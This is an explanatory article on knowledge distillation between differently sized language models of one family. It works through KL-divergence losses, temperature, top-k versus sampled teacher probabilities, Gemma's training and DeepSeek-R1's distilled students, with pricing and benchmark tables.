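# Knowledge distillation between large and small models of the same frontier family

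## What is distillation between models of one family?

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the behavior of another, the teacher, which supplies the training signal. In the classic case, the teacher is large and expensive to run, and the student is small and cheap. Frontier AI companies sell their language models in families, and the differently sized models in one family, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Haiku, are siblings. Distillation is a common way to make the smaller sibling. *The distillation panic*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, quotes an Anthropic blog post saying that frontier labs "routinely distill their own models to create smaller, cheaper versions for their customers". The quote confirms the practice for the industry in general but names no product, and it is much harder to establish how any particular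 small model was made.

### The families on sale in late 2026

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. They quote one price per million input tokens, which the customer sends, and a higher price per million output tokens, which the model writes.

Osmani's *Which Claude model should you build with?* (2026) compares the four Claude models that Anthropic has on general sale: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's range runs from GPT-6 Luna at the bottom, through GPT-6.2 Sol, to GPT-6.2 Astra at the top. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Sol as the model for everyday work. Google used to call its smaller Gemini models Flash and its larger ones Pro, and it still sells Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Gemini 4 models in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* are named Hydrogen, Neon, Argon and Carbon.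 Carbon is the most capable of them at reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing*. Hydrogen is the successor to the Flash line, at least according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), an entry in a software directory.

The Claude prices below come from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, except Fable's, which comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Luna price comes from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026), and the other two OpenAI prices come from Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026).

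| Developer | Model | Input, $ per million tokens | Output, $ per million tokens | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | Five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | Higher for very long prompts |
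| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 3.75 | Doubles on 1 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1.50 | 7.50 | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 3 | 15 | |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | 4 | 20 | |

Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5. A company that sorts a million customer emails a day, with 500 input tokens and 20 output tokens per email, would pay $60 a day for Haiku 5.5, $1,200 for Sonnet 5.5 and $2,400 for Opus 5.5. These figures exclude any reasoning the model writes before it answers, which counts as output. Over a year, the difference between Haiku and Sonnet is about $416,000. If Haiku sorts the emails well enough, the company has no reason to pay for a more expensive model.

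Anthropic gives its customers roughly this advice. Osmani recommends Haiku for classification, routing and extraction in bulk, and for "subagents", copies that search files or read logs for a larger model, where wrong answers are easy to spot. Customers can also raise a model's effort setting so that it reasons for longer. But Osmani warns that more effort will not give a model knowledge or skill it lacks, and for those the customer has to use a larger model. Distillation is meant to put some of that knowledge and skill into the small model beforehand.

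Price is a poor guide to a model's size, because it can change for reasons unrelated to size. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) points out that Haiku 4.5, the previous version, cost ten times as much per token as Haiku 5.5. The real reduction is closer to eightfold, because the new model splits text into smaller pieces, and Willison's test prompt came to about 1.25 times as many tokens. OpenAI cut its own prices by half or more in September, and Franzen reports that the company credited improvements in how it runs the models. Google doubled the price of Gemini 4 Carbon on 1 December by ending a promotion.

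Models in the same family can have different names without differing in size. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same weights. Anthropic describes them as one underlying model, offered to everyone as Fable, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and to approved organisations as Mythos. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records no other difference in its review of the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Fable and Mythos are therefore not siblings in the sense relevant here, and a comparison between them measures the effect of safeguards rather than size.

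Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. Its tokens cost 40% of what Fable 5.1's did. Distillation would produce a cheaper model that catches up with a more expensive one, but so would better data or longer training, so the result alone is not evidence that Opus 5.5 had a teacher model.

### From text to probabilities

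Inside a language model are its parameters, or weights: the numbers that training adjusts. Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download, comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion of them. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, which is why a smaller network is cheaper to run. (Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the total can mislead.)

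Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has a hundred thousand or more entries. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities make up the next-token distribution. The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

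Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A large model gives them logits of 2.77, 1.10 and 0. The exponentials are about 16, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A small model with logits of 1.61, 1.39 and 0 gets exponentials of about 5, 4 and 1, and probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. Both models give the right answer the highest probability, but in the small one Sydney is close behind.

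To train the small model towards the large one, engineers need a single number for how far apart the two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. With *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, the formula is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over every token *x* in the vocabulary.

| Token | Teacher, p | Student, q | p / q | p · ln(p / q) |
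|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.600 | 0.376 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.375 | −0.147 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.500 | −0.035 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | **0.194** |

The divergence here is 0.194. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical, and it is never negative, although single terms can be. It is also asymmetric, so swapping *p* and *q* gives a different value, 0.227. The table uses forward KL, which weights each token by the teacher's probability and so penalizes the student most for giving too little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability, which penalizes the student for giving too much probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. In the example, nearly all of that penalty comes from Sydney.

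### Training without a teacher

A language model's first and longest stage of training is pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. If the text in the example continues with "Canberra", the student's error is −ln 0.50, or 0.69, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This error is also a KL divergence, measured against a distribution that puts all its probability on the token that actually came next. Unlike a teacher's distribution, that target carries no information about how likely Sydney is compared with Melbourne.

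Post-training refers to the stages that follow pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example prompts with good answers, and the error depends, as in pre-training, on how low a probability the model gave each token of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a program or another model assigns each a reward, and training makes the attempts with high rewards more likely. Distillation can replace or supplement any of these stages, so a small model may have had a teacher in one stage but not another.

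### Origins

The idea is older than language models of this kind. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil began with ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, whose combined predictions were very accurate but very slow to compute. They used an ensemble to label many artificial examples, then trained one small neural network on those labels. The network came close to the ensemble's accuracy at around a thousandth of its size.

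Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean (2015) gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They argued that much of what a trained network has learned is contained in the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers. In one speech recognition test, a single network classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, and an ensemble of ten reached 61.1%. A single network distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%, keeping most of the improvement with a tenth of the computation.

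### Three signals from a teacher

A developer can copy more than one thing from a language model because it generates hundreds or thousands of tokens in a row, while a classifier gives one answer per question.

The developer runs the teacher over some text and trains the student to match the teacher's next-token distribution at every position, usually by minimising a KL divergence. This requires access to the teacher's logits. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) puts Gemma 3, Google's family of small models, in the general category this method comes from, in which a large teacher trains a smaller student.

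The teacher writes answers, and the student is trained on them with supervised fine-tuning, as if people had written them. This method requires only the teacher's text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on the reasoning traces of its large model R1 (the intermediate text R1 writes before a final answer).

In one form of distillation, the student generates text and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token at that point. Alibaba trained the small models in its Qwen3 family this way, using a large teacher. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but as Hugging Face notes, it gives a single reward for the whole attempt, while a teacher gives feedback on each token.

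Engineers call training on text that the student did not write off-policy distillation, and training on text that it did write on-policy distillation.

A developer distilling its own model can use any of these signals because it has the teacher's weights. Outsiders usually get only text, so adversarial distillation (training on another developer's outputs without permission) relies mainly on text. Comparing two models token by token is simplest when both split text into the same tokens. According to Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 uses the same tokenizer as every Claude model since version 4.7, so its tokens match those of Sonnet and Opus 5.5. This removes one practical obstacle to distillation between them, but it is not evidence that Anthropic did it.

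The word "distillation" now also covers cases with no larger model involved. In many of the 2026 training recipes that Hugging Face surveys, the teachers are the same size as the student. For DeepSeek-V4, for example, the developer trained a separate expert for each domain, then merged the experts into one student by having them score the student's text. For Composer 2.5, Cursor, a maker of coding software, used the same model as both teacher and student, with a hint added to the teacher's prompt. So a developer's statement that it used distillation doesn't show that the teacher was a larger model from the same family.

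### Neighbouring techniques

Quantization also makes a model cheaper to run, but it does so by storing the existing weights at lower precision, without training a student. Going from 16 to 4 bits per parameter shrinks a model with 70 billion parameters from 140 to 35 gigabytes without changing the number of parameters. Pruning reduces that number by removing parts of a trained network, and developers often follow it with distillation to recover lost performance. They sometimes use distillation after quantization too, with the full-precision model as the teacher.

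The distinction between distillation and training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated, is much less clear. Distillation through the teacher's text always uses synthetic data, but a student can also train on synthetic data without imitating anyone's solutions. For example, a model can write thousands of mathematics problems for which a separate program computes the answers. Many ordinary uses of synthetic data fall between these two cases. Interconnects describes a developer that uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small specialised model that converts PDF files into clean text. The small model then converts many files, and a new model trains on the output. The essay reasonably leaves open whether the new model is a distillation of GPT, since GPT wrote none of the text it trained on but influenced how all of that text was converted.

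Training a small model with help from a larger one in the same family does not always clearly count as distillation. The large model may pick the better of two answers by the small one, or check the small model's work during reinforcement learning. Interconnects counts both uses as distillation in the loose sense common among practitioners. In the stricter sense, the student must learn to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, text or token-by-token judgements. A choice between two answers does not clearly meet the stricter definition, so a developer could truthfully describe the same training run as distillation or as training with AI feedback.

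## How does a student learn from the teacher's probabilities?

Distilling from probabilities is much like ordinary pre-training, except that the student is trained to match the teacher's next-token distribution, either instead of the actual next token or in addition to it.

### One training step

The training software takes a batch of text, splits it into tokens and runs both models on it. Each model produces a next-token distribution at every position, so a passage of 4,096 tokens gives 4,096 pairs of distributions. A loss function measures how much the two distributions in each pair differ, and the average over all positions is the loss for the batch. The software then works backwards through the student's network to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. It adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leaving the teacher's weights unchanged.

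Comparing the student's probabilities with the teacher's only makes sense if both models have the same preceding text. In *Sparse Logit Sampling*, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) packed several documents into each training sequence but initially shuffled them differently for the two models, so after the first document the teacher's predictions depended on text that the student did not have. Their student kept 90% of the benefit of running the teacher live, and 96% once they matched the order.

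### The loss and its gradient

Write pᵢ for the teacher's probability for token *i*, qᵢ for the student's, and zᵢ for the student's logit. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on an earlier generation of Gemma, defines the loss at one position as the cross-entropy:

L = −Σ pᵢ · ln qᵢ

The cross-entropy equals the KL divergence KL(p‖q) plus a term that depends only on the teacher. The student cannot change that term, so lowering the cross-entropy lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

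Softmax sets qᵢ to e^zᵢ divided by Σ e^zₖ, so ln qᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σ e^zₖ. Substituting this into the loss, and using the fact that the teacher's probabilities sum to 1, gives

L = −Σ pᵢzᵢ + ln Σ e^zₖ

The gradient with respect to a logit is the rate at which the loss rises as that logit rises. For the logit zⱼ, the first term contributes −pⱼ. The second contributes e^zⱼ / Σ e^zₖ, which is just qⱼ. So

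∂L/∂zⱼ = qⱼ − pⱼ

or the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student gives a token too much probability, the gradient is positive and training pushes the logit down. If it gives too little, training pushes the logit up. Ordinary next-token training follows the same formula, with a target of 1 for the token that actually came next and 0 for every other token.

### Why a distribution carries more information than a word

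Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a", the vocabulary has four tokens, and the next word in the training text is "mug".

| Token | Student, q | One-word target | Gradient | Teacher, p | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.40 | 0 | +0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| mug | 0.20 | 1 | −0.80 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| bowl | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.09 | +0.11 |
| shoe | 0.20 | 0 | +0.20 | 0.01 | +0.19 |

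The one-word target lowers the probability of "cup", although it is the most likely word, and lowers "bowl" and "shoe" by the same amount, although people sometimes drink tea from bowls. If each logit moved by the full size of its gradient, the student's probability for "cup" would drop from 0.40 to 0.26, and "mug" would rise to 0.43. With the teacher's distribution as the target, the same step gives 0.46 for "cup", 0.21 for "mug", 0.17 for "bowl" and 0.16 for "shoe", moving all four probabilities towards the teacher's.

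One-word targets give the right gradient on average. If this exact text came up a hundred times, and "cup" followed 60 times, "mug" 30 times, "bowl" nine times and "shoe" once, the average of the hundred gradients would match the last column of the table. But a long passage almost never recurs word for word, so in ordinary training the model sees only one of the possible continuations and has to infer the rest from similar passages. The teacher has already estimated these probabilities, and its distribution gives them to the student directly. Hinton and colleagues therefore expected a student to need less data. The student's gradients also vary less from one example to the next, so it can be trained with a higher learning rate.

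Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) used images of handwritten digits to test how much a student can learn from the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. Training the smaller network to also match the large one's probabilities cut its errors to 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training data. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after they corrected its general tendency to give 3 too low a score. It could learn about 3s only from the probability the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

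A student also learns the teacher's mistakes this way, and a teacher can be a poor guide to text unlike its training data. When Anshumann and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the teacher on a set of educational web pages, distillation lowered a small student's loss only from 2.99 to 2.98. When they first trained the teacher on the same kind of pages, the loss fell to 2.96.

### Temperature and the mixed loss

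The teacher in the digit experiment almost always gave one digit a probability close to 1. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one handwritten 2 has a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, while for another 2 these probabilities are reversed. The difference reflects the shapes of the two handwritten digits, but probabilities this small barely affect the loss.

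Their solution was to divide all the logits by a number *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

qᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zₖ/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values flatten the distribution. At *T* = 2, the teacher's probabilities in the tea example go from 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 to about 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06. Both models use the same raised temperature during training, and the student returns to a temperature of 1 afterwards.

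With temperature, the gradient becomes (qⱼ − pⱼ)/T, where both probabilities are the flattened ones. Flattening also brings the two distributions closer together, so at high temperatures the gradient shrinks roughly with the square of *T*. Hinton and colleagues therefore multiply the teacher's part of the loss by T² when they combine it with the ordinary next-token loss:

L = (1 − α) · L(next token) + α · T² · L(teacher)

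The weight α balances the two losses. At a temperature of 1, mixing the losses is the same as mixing the targets. With α at 0.5, the target in the tea example would be 0.65 for "mug", 0.30 for "cup", and 0.05 for "bowl" and "shoe" together. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results with much less weight on the correct answer than on the teacher's probabilities. They suggest that a small student can't match the teacher exactly, and that it helps if its errors tend towards the right answer.

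Developers of language models have adapted this recipe. In pre-training, they typically apply the temperature only to the teacher's logits when they prepare the targets, according to *Let the Data Decide* (Yuan, Li and Xu, 2026). The loss in the Gemma 2 report has no temperature. A language model often already spreads its probability over several reasonable tokens, so flattening the distribution further probably helps less.

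The right balance between the losses seems to depend on the text. Yuan and colleagues at Baidu continued the pre-training of one model on the same data with each loss separately. The next-token loss gave better results on hard mathematics and reasoning, and the teacher's distribution on common sense and reading comprehension. They then used the next-token loss for mathematics and code and the teacher's distribution for everything else, which beat both single-loss runs overall. Choosing the loss token by token, based on how certain the teacher was or how much probability it gave the actual next token, did not work as well as this split by subject.

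### Storing the teacher's probabilities

A developer can run the teacher during training, or run it once over the text beforehand and save its probabilities. Saving them is useful for a company with several small models to train. Anshumann and colleagues point out that one saved set can be used to train a whole family of students. But full distributions take a lot of storage, because each has an entry for every token in the vocabulary.

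The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any developer's actual storage. They assume a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and a training run of 10 trillion tokens.

| Saved data | Bytes per position | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution, 2 bytes per entry | 512,000 | About 5 exabytes |
| 256 entries, 6 bytes each | 1,536 | About 15 petabytes |
| 12 entries, 3 bytes each | 36 | 360 terabytes |
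| The text alone, 4 bytes per token | 4 | 40 terabytes |

An exabyte is a thousand petabytes, or a million terabytes. A shortened list needs more bytes per entry because it has to record which token each probability belongs to. In the second row, identifying the token takes four of the six bytes. Anshumann and colleagues similarly estimate 128 petabytes per trillion tokens for Llama 3, whose vocabulary is about half as large. That works out to one byte per entry. The three-byte format in the table is also theirs.

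### Keeping only the top entries

The simplest way to shorten the list is to keep the *k* most likely tokens, set the other probabilities to zero and scale up the remaining ones to sum to 1. In the tea example, keeping the top two tokens changes their probabilities from 0.60 and 0.30 to 0.67 and 0.33. The student then learns to give "cup" a higher probability than the teacher did, and to give "bowl" a probability of zero.

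The student learns the same inflated probabilities even without the scaling. If the kept probabilities sum to *a*, here 0.9, the derivation above gives a gradient of a·qⱼ − pⱼ, which is zero only when qⱼ = pⱼ/a. Anshumann and colleagues show that students trained this way are overconfident about the top tokens.

Another version scales the student's probabilities in the same way, so the loss compares the two models only on the kept tokens. This loss no longer pushes the probabilities of the other tokens to zero, but it also puts no limit on how much probability the student gives them. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) points out that such a loss depends only on the differences between the kept logits. In the tea example, both models give "cup" twice the probability of "mug", so the loss over the top two tokens is already zero, and nothing corrects the 20% that the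 student gives to "shoe".

Anshumann and colleagues propose drawing tokens at random from the teacher's distribution instead. They draw 50 times at each position, allowing repeats, and use each token's share of the draws as its target. On average, the 50 draws contain about 12 different tokens. In the tea example, "cup" would come up around 30 times and "mug" around 15. "Shoe" would come up at least once in about 40% of cases, giving it a target of 0.02 or more, and would otherwise get a target of zero. Over many positions its average target is 0.01, the same as the teacher's probability. The gradient is the student's probability minus the target, so it is also correct on average. Ordinary training on real text works on the same principle but with a single draw, which makes it much noisier.

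The comparison used a student with 300 million parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The figure for ordinary training differs between two of the paper's tables.

| Training target | Entries per position | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual next token | 1 | 2.81 | 0.4% or 1.2% |
| Top k | 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
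| Top k | 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
| Top k | 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| Random draws | About 12 | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| Full distribution | All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

A student trained on only the teacher's top 12 entries did worse than one trained without a teacher, but a student trained on 12 entries drawn at random did as well as one trained on the full distribution. This happened because the gradients from the top 12 entries pointed 58 degrees away from the full distribution's, while those from the random draws were only 4 degrees off. Training from saved draws was also 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as training with the teacher running live.

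Another fix is to add a single entry for all the probability outside the top *k*, so that the student at least learns how much there is. With 50 stored tokens, this lowered the loss from 2.80 to 2.77. Yuan and colleagues describe a similar split in the training of LFM2, a family of small models from Liquid AI. Giving the leftover probability to the actual next token instead lowered the loss further, to 2.75, but it took 100 stored tokens.

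Studies disagree about how much damage top-*k* does in practice. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* lists recent work that keeps between 10 and 128 entries, in which several groups found the shortcut harmless or even helpful. But it also cites Busbridge and colleagues (2025), who measured a 0.11 increase in loss at 128 entries, and Shen and colleagues (2026), who found that lists covering 99.99% of the probability could leave out tokens that determined how a model used its tools.

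The groups probably disagree partly because they measured different things. In a larger test by Anshumann and colleagues, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, training on the top 12 entries gave a clearly worse loss than ordinary training, 2.50 against 2.37. But that student scored higher on benchmarks, 56.6 against 55.6, because benchmark scores depend mostly on picking the right answer and aren't lowered by overconfidence. Training on random draws scored 57.5, the same as training on the full distribution. A group that looks only at benchmark scores could therefore easily miss the bias from using the top entries.

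Yuan and colleagues found that teachers are more certain about mathematics and code than about general text, so a short list of probabilities leaves out less in those domains. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) kept just 15 entries per position for reasoning traces, about 0.01% of the vocabulary. Saving them in advance cut the time per training step by 38%. A short list may well be good enough for text like this, but I would not assume the same for pre-training on the open web.

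### What Google did with Gemma

Google's Gemma models are the best-documented case of a frontier developer using this method. For Gemma 2, Google DeepMind trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each, one without a teacher and one with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

A second comparison used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average next-token loss, so lower is better.

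| Student's parameters | Ordinary training | With a 7-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The 400-million-parameter model trained with a teacher matched a model two and a half times its size trained without one. These comparisons use equal amounts of text but don't count the computation needed to run the teacher. That suited Google DeepMind, which wanted to get more out of each token when training small models for far longer than usual. Of the three Gemma 2 sizes it released, it used distillation to train the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models but not the 27-billion one.

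The report also cites the improvement from the first Gemma 2B to the second as confirmation that distillation works. This is weaker evidence than the paired training runs, because the architecture also changed between the two generations.

Google DeepMind used distillation to train every size of the next generation, Gemma 3. Its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes sampling 256 logits per token, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, then setting the probabilities of all unsampled entries to zero and rescaling the others to sum to 1. This resembles the method of Anshumann and colleagues, but it is unclear whether the targets are each token's share of the samples or the teacher's own probabilities, rescaled. If they are the teacher's rescaled probabilities, some of the top-*k* bias remains, though it should be small with 256 entries. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) also describes a shortened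 teacher distribution for the smaller Gemini models.

Google has confirmed using distillation for Gemma 2 and 3, but not for Gemma 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pre-training and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, but its account of training does not mention distillation. Its reference list also omits the paper by Hinton and colleagues, which both earlier reports cite. Hugging Face infers from the similar post-training recipe that Google used some distillation in post-training. That is a reasonable guess, and the same reasoning extends to pre-training.

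### Why the models normally share a tokenizer

The loss subtracts the teacher's probability for each token from the student's, so both models need the same list of tokens. They also need to split the text at the same places. If the teacher treats "Canberra" as one token and the student splits it into "Can" and "berra", the student has to predict the next token after "Can", but the teacher has no distribution at that point to compare with the student's.

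A developer can easily avoid this problem within its own family by using one tokenizer for every size. Google DeepMind gave Gemma 3 the tokenizer from Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 4 the one from Gemini 2.5. As with Claude, the shared tokenizer makes distillation easier but doesn't prove that it happened.

Sharing a tokenizer puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, because each token in the vocabulary needs its own parameters. These take up 302 million parameters in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, or about 30% of the model, compared with about 5% in the 27-billion version. A small model designed on its own might do better with a smaller vocabulary and more parameters for everything else.

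A student can learn from a teacher with a different tokenizer, but matching the two vocabularies takes extra work. *CSD* (2026) does this with a set of tokens that both models can represent, and tests it on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B, which come from different developers. Using only the top 128 entries of the teacher's distribution gave an average score of 33.59, within 0.25 points of the score with the full distribution, and halved the time per training step.

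## How does a student learn from text the teacher has written?

The developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws out the answers that fail a check, and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Engineers call this sequence-level distillation because the student learns from whole answers instead of the teacher's probabilities at each position. This method requires neither the teacher's logits nor its tokenizer.

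### Replacing every possible answer with one

The method comes from machine translation. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, started from the probability a model gives to a complete sentence, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. If P(y) is the teacher's probability for the complete answer *y*, and Q(y) is the student's, the loss has the same form as the one for single tokens:

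L = −Σ P(y) · ln Q(y)

But the sum now runs over every answer the teacher could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of ten tokens, far too many to add up. Kim and Rush had the teacher write a single translation, ŷ, and treated it as if its probability were 1:

L ≈ −ln Q(ŷ)

This is the ordinary loss for supervised fine-tuning. The teacher's probabilities no longer appear in it, so the developer doesn't need them, and the student can split ŷ into tokens with its own tokenizer.

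Kim and Rush tested this on English-to-German translation, with a teacher of 221 million parameters and a student of 84 million. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The student scored 14.7 with ordinary training, 15.4 when it also matched the teacher's probabilities word by word, and 18.9 when it trained on the teacher's translations. The teacher scored only 17.7 when it picked the most likely word at each step, but 19.5 with beam search, a slower procedure that keeps several partial sentences and chooses the most likely complete one. The training translations came from beam search, so the student learned to produce similar translations without the search, and it ran ten times as fast as the teacher.

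Kim and Rush suggest that training on a single translation from the teacher works because a small student does better if it uses its parameters to model one good translation rather than all the possible ones. When the teacher wrote a translation word by word, it gave the result an average probability of only 1.3%, so a single translation captures little of its full distribution. After distillation, the student gave its own translation an average probability of 16.9%, up from 0.9%. Its perplexity on human translations rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so it became worse at predicting what a human translator would write, even though its own translations were better.

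### What a single answer leaves out

A single answer represents much less of the teacher's distribution when answers are long. If the teacher gives each token it writes a probability of 0.8, a 20-token sentence has a probability of about 1.2%, and a 5,000-token reasoning trace has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁸⁰.

Developers of reasoning models now usually draw answers at random from the teacher instead of using beam search, according to *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alibaba Cloud. The gradient is correct on average, as it is with Anshumann and colleagues' random tokens, but a sampled answer supplies one token at each position, while their method supplies 50.

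With so few draws, training on the teacher's text can move the student's probabilities in the opposite direction from training on the teacher's full distribution. In the tea example, the full distribution would lower the student's probability for "shoe". But the teacher writes "shoe" about once in a hundred answers, and a full gradient step on that answer raises the student's probability from 0.20 to 0.43. Yan and colleagues call this a misleading gradient. If one token in a hundred is this unlikely, a 5,000-token trace contains about 50 of them.

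During training, the student only continues text the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, and small deviations can build up over a long answer. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

### The DeepSeek-R1 students

The best-known use of the method on reasoning traces is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 804,745 examples, about half of them mathematics and a quarter code. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, for a total of about 4.3 billion, a tiny fraction of the trillions used in pre-training.

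DeepSeek produced the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples by sampling several answers to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. It checked answers with fixed rules where it could, and otherwise had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, compare them with a reference solution. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

Filtering the teacher's text for correctness changes what the student copies. If the teacher solves a problem in three attempts out of ten, the student trains only on those three, which are better than the teacher's average attempt. But problems the teacher never solves drop out of the training data.

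The reasoning examples came from an intermediate version of R1, and many of the 200,000 other examples came from DeepSeek-V3's training data, though *DeepSeek-R1* describes the examples as generated with R1. DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 itself on this set. R1 then went through a final round of reinforcement learning that the students did not get, which included rewards for harmless answers.

The scores below are percentages from the report and reflect the state of the field in early 2025. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench uses programming contest problems.

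| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
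| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests and lost to it on science and programming. This comparison is weak evidence about distillation because GPT-4o did not write long reasoning traces before answering.

DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning instead of a teacher, for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. It scored 47.0 on AIME, compared with 72.6 for the distilled model of the same size, and also scored lower on the other three tests. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions the model already finds some of the time, while a teacher can supply solutions the student would rarely or never find. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning on two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion parameters,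 their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer.

This comparison covers only one reinforcement learning recipe and one distillation recipe, and it leaves out the cost of training R1. Distillation is cheaper for a developer that already has a strong large model, as a company making a smaller sibling usually does. A developer can also apply reinforcement learning to a distilled student. DeepSeek expected this to improve its students substantially but left the work to others.

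### Why the reasoning traces matter

One of DeepSeek's training examples is a competition problem whose answer is 12. A student trained on only the problem and the answer would have just a token or two to learn from, and they wouldn't show how to reach the answer. In the trace, the teacher's written reasoning, the teacher turns the problem into a question about distances, derives a formula, rechecks it because it looks too simple, and works through the factors of 289. Each step is much easier to predict from the text before it than the answer is from the problem alone.

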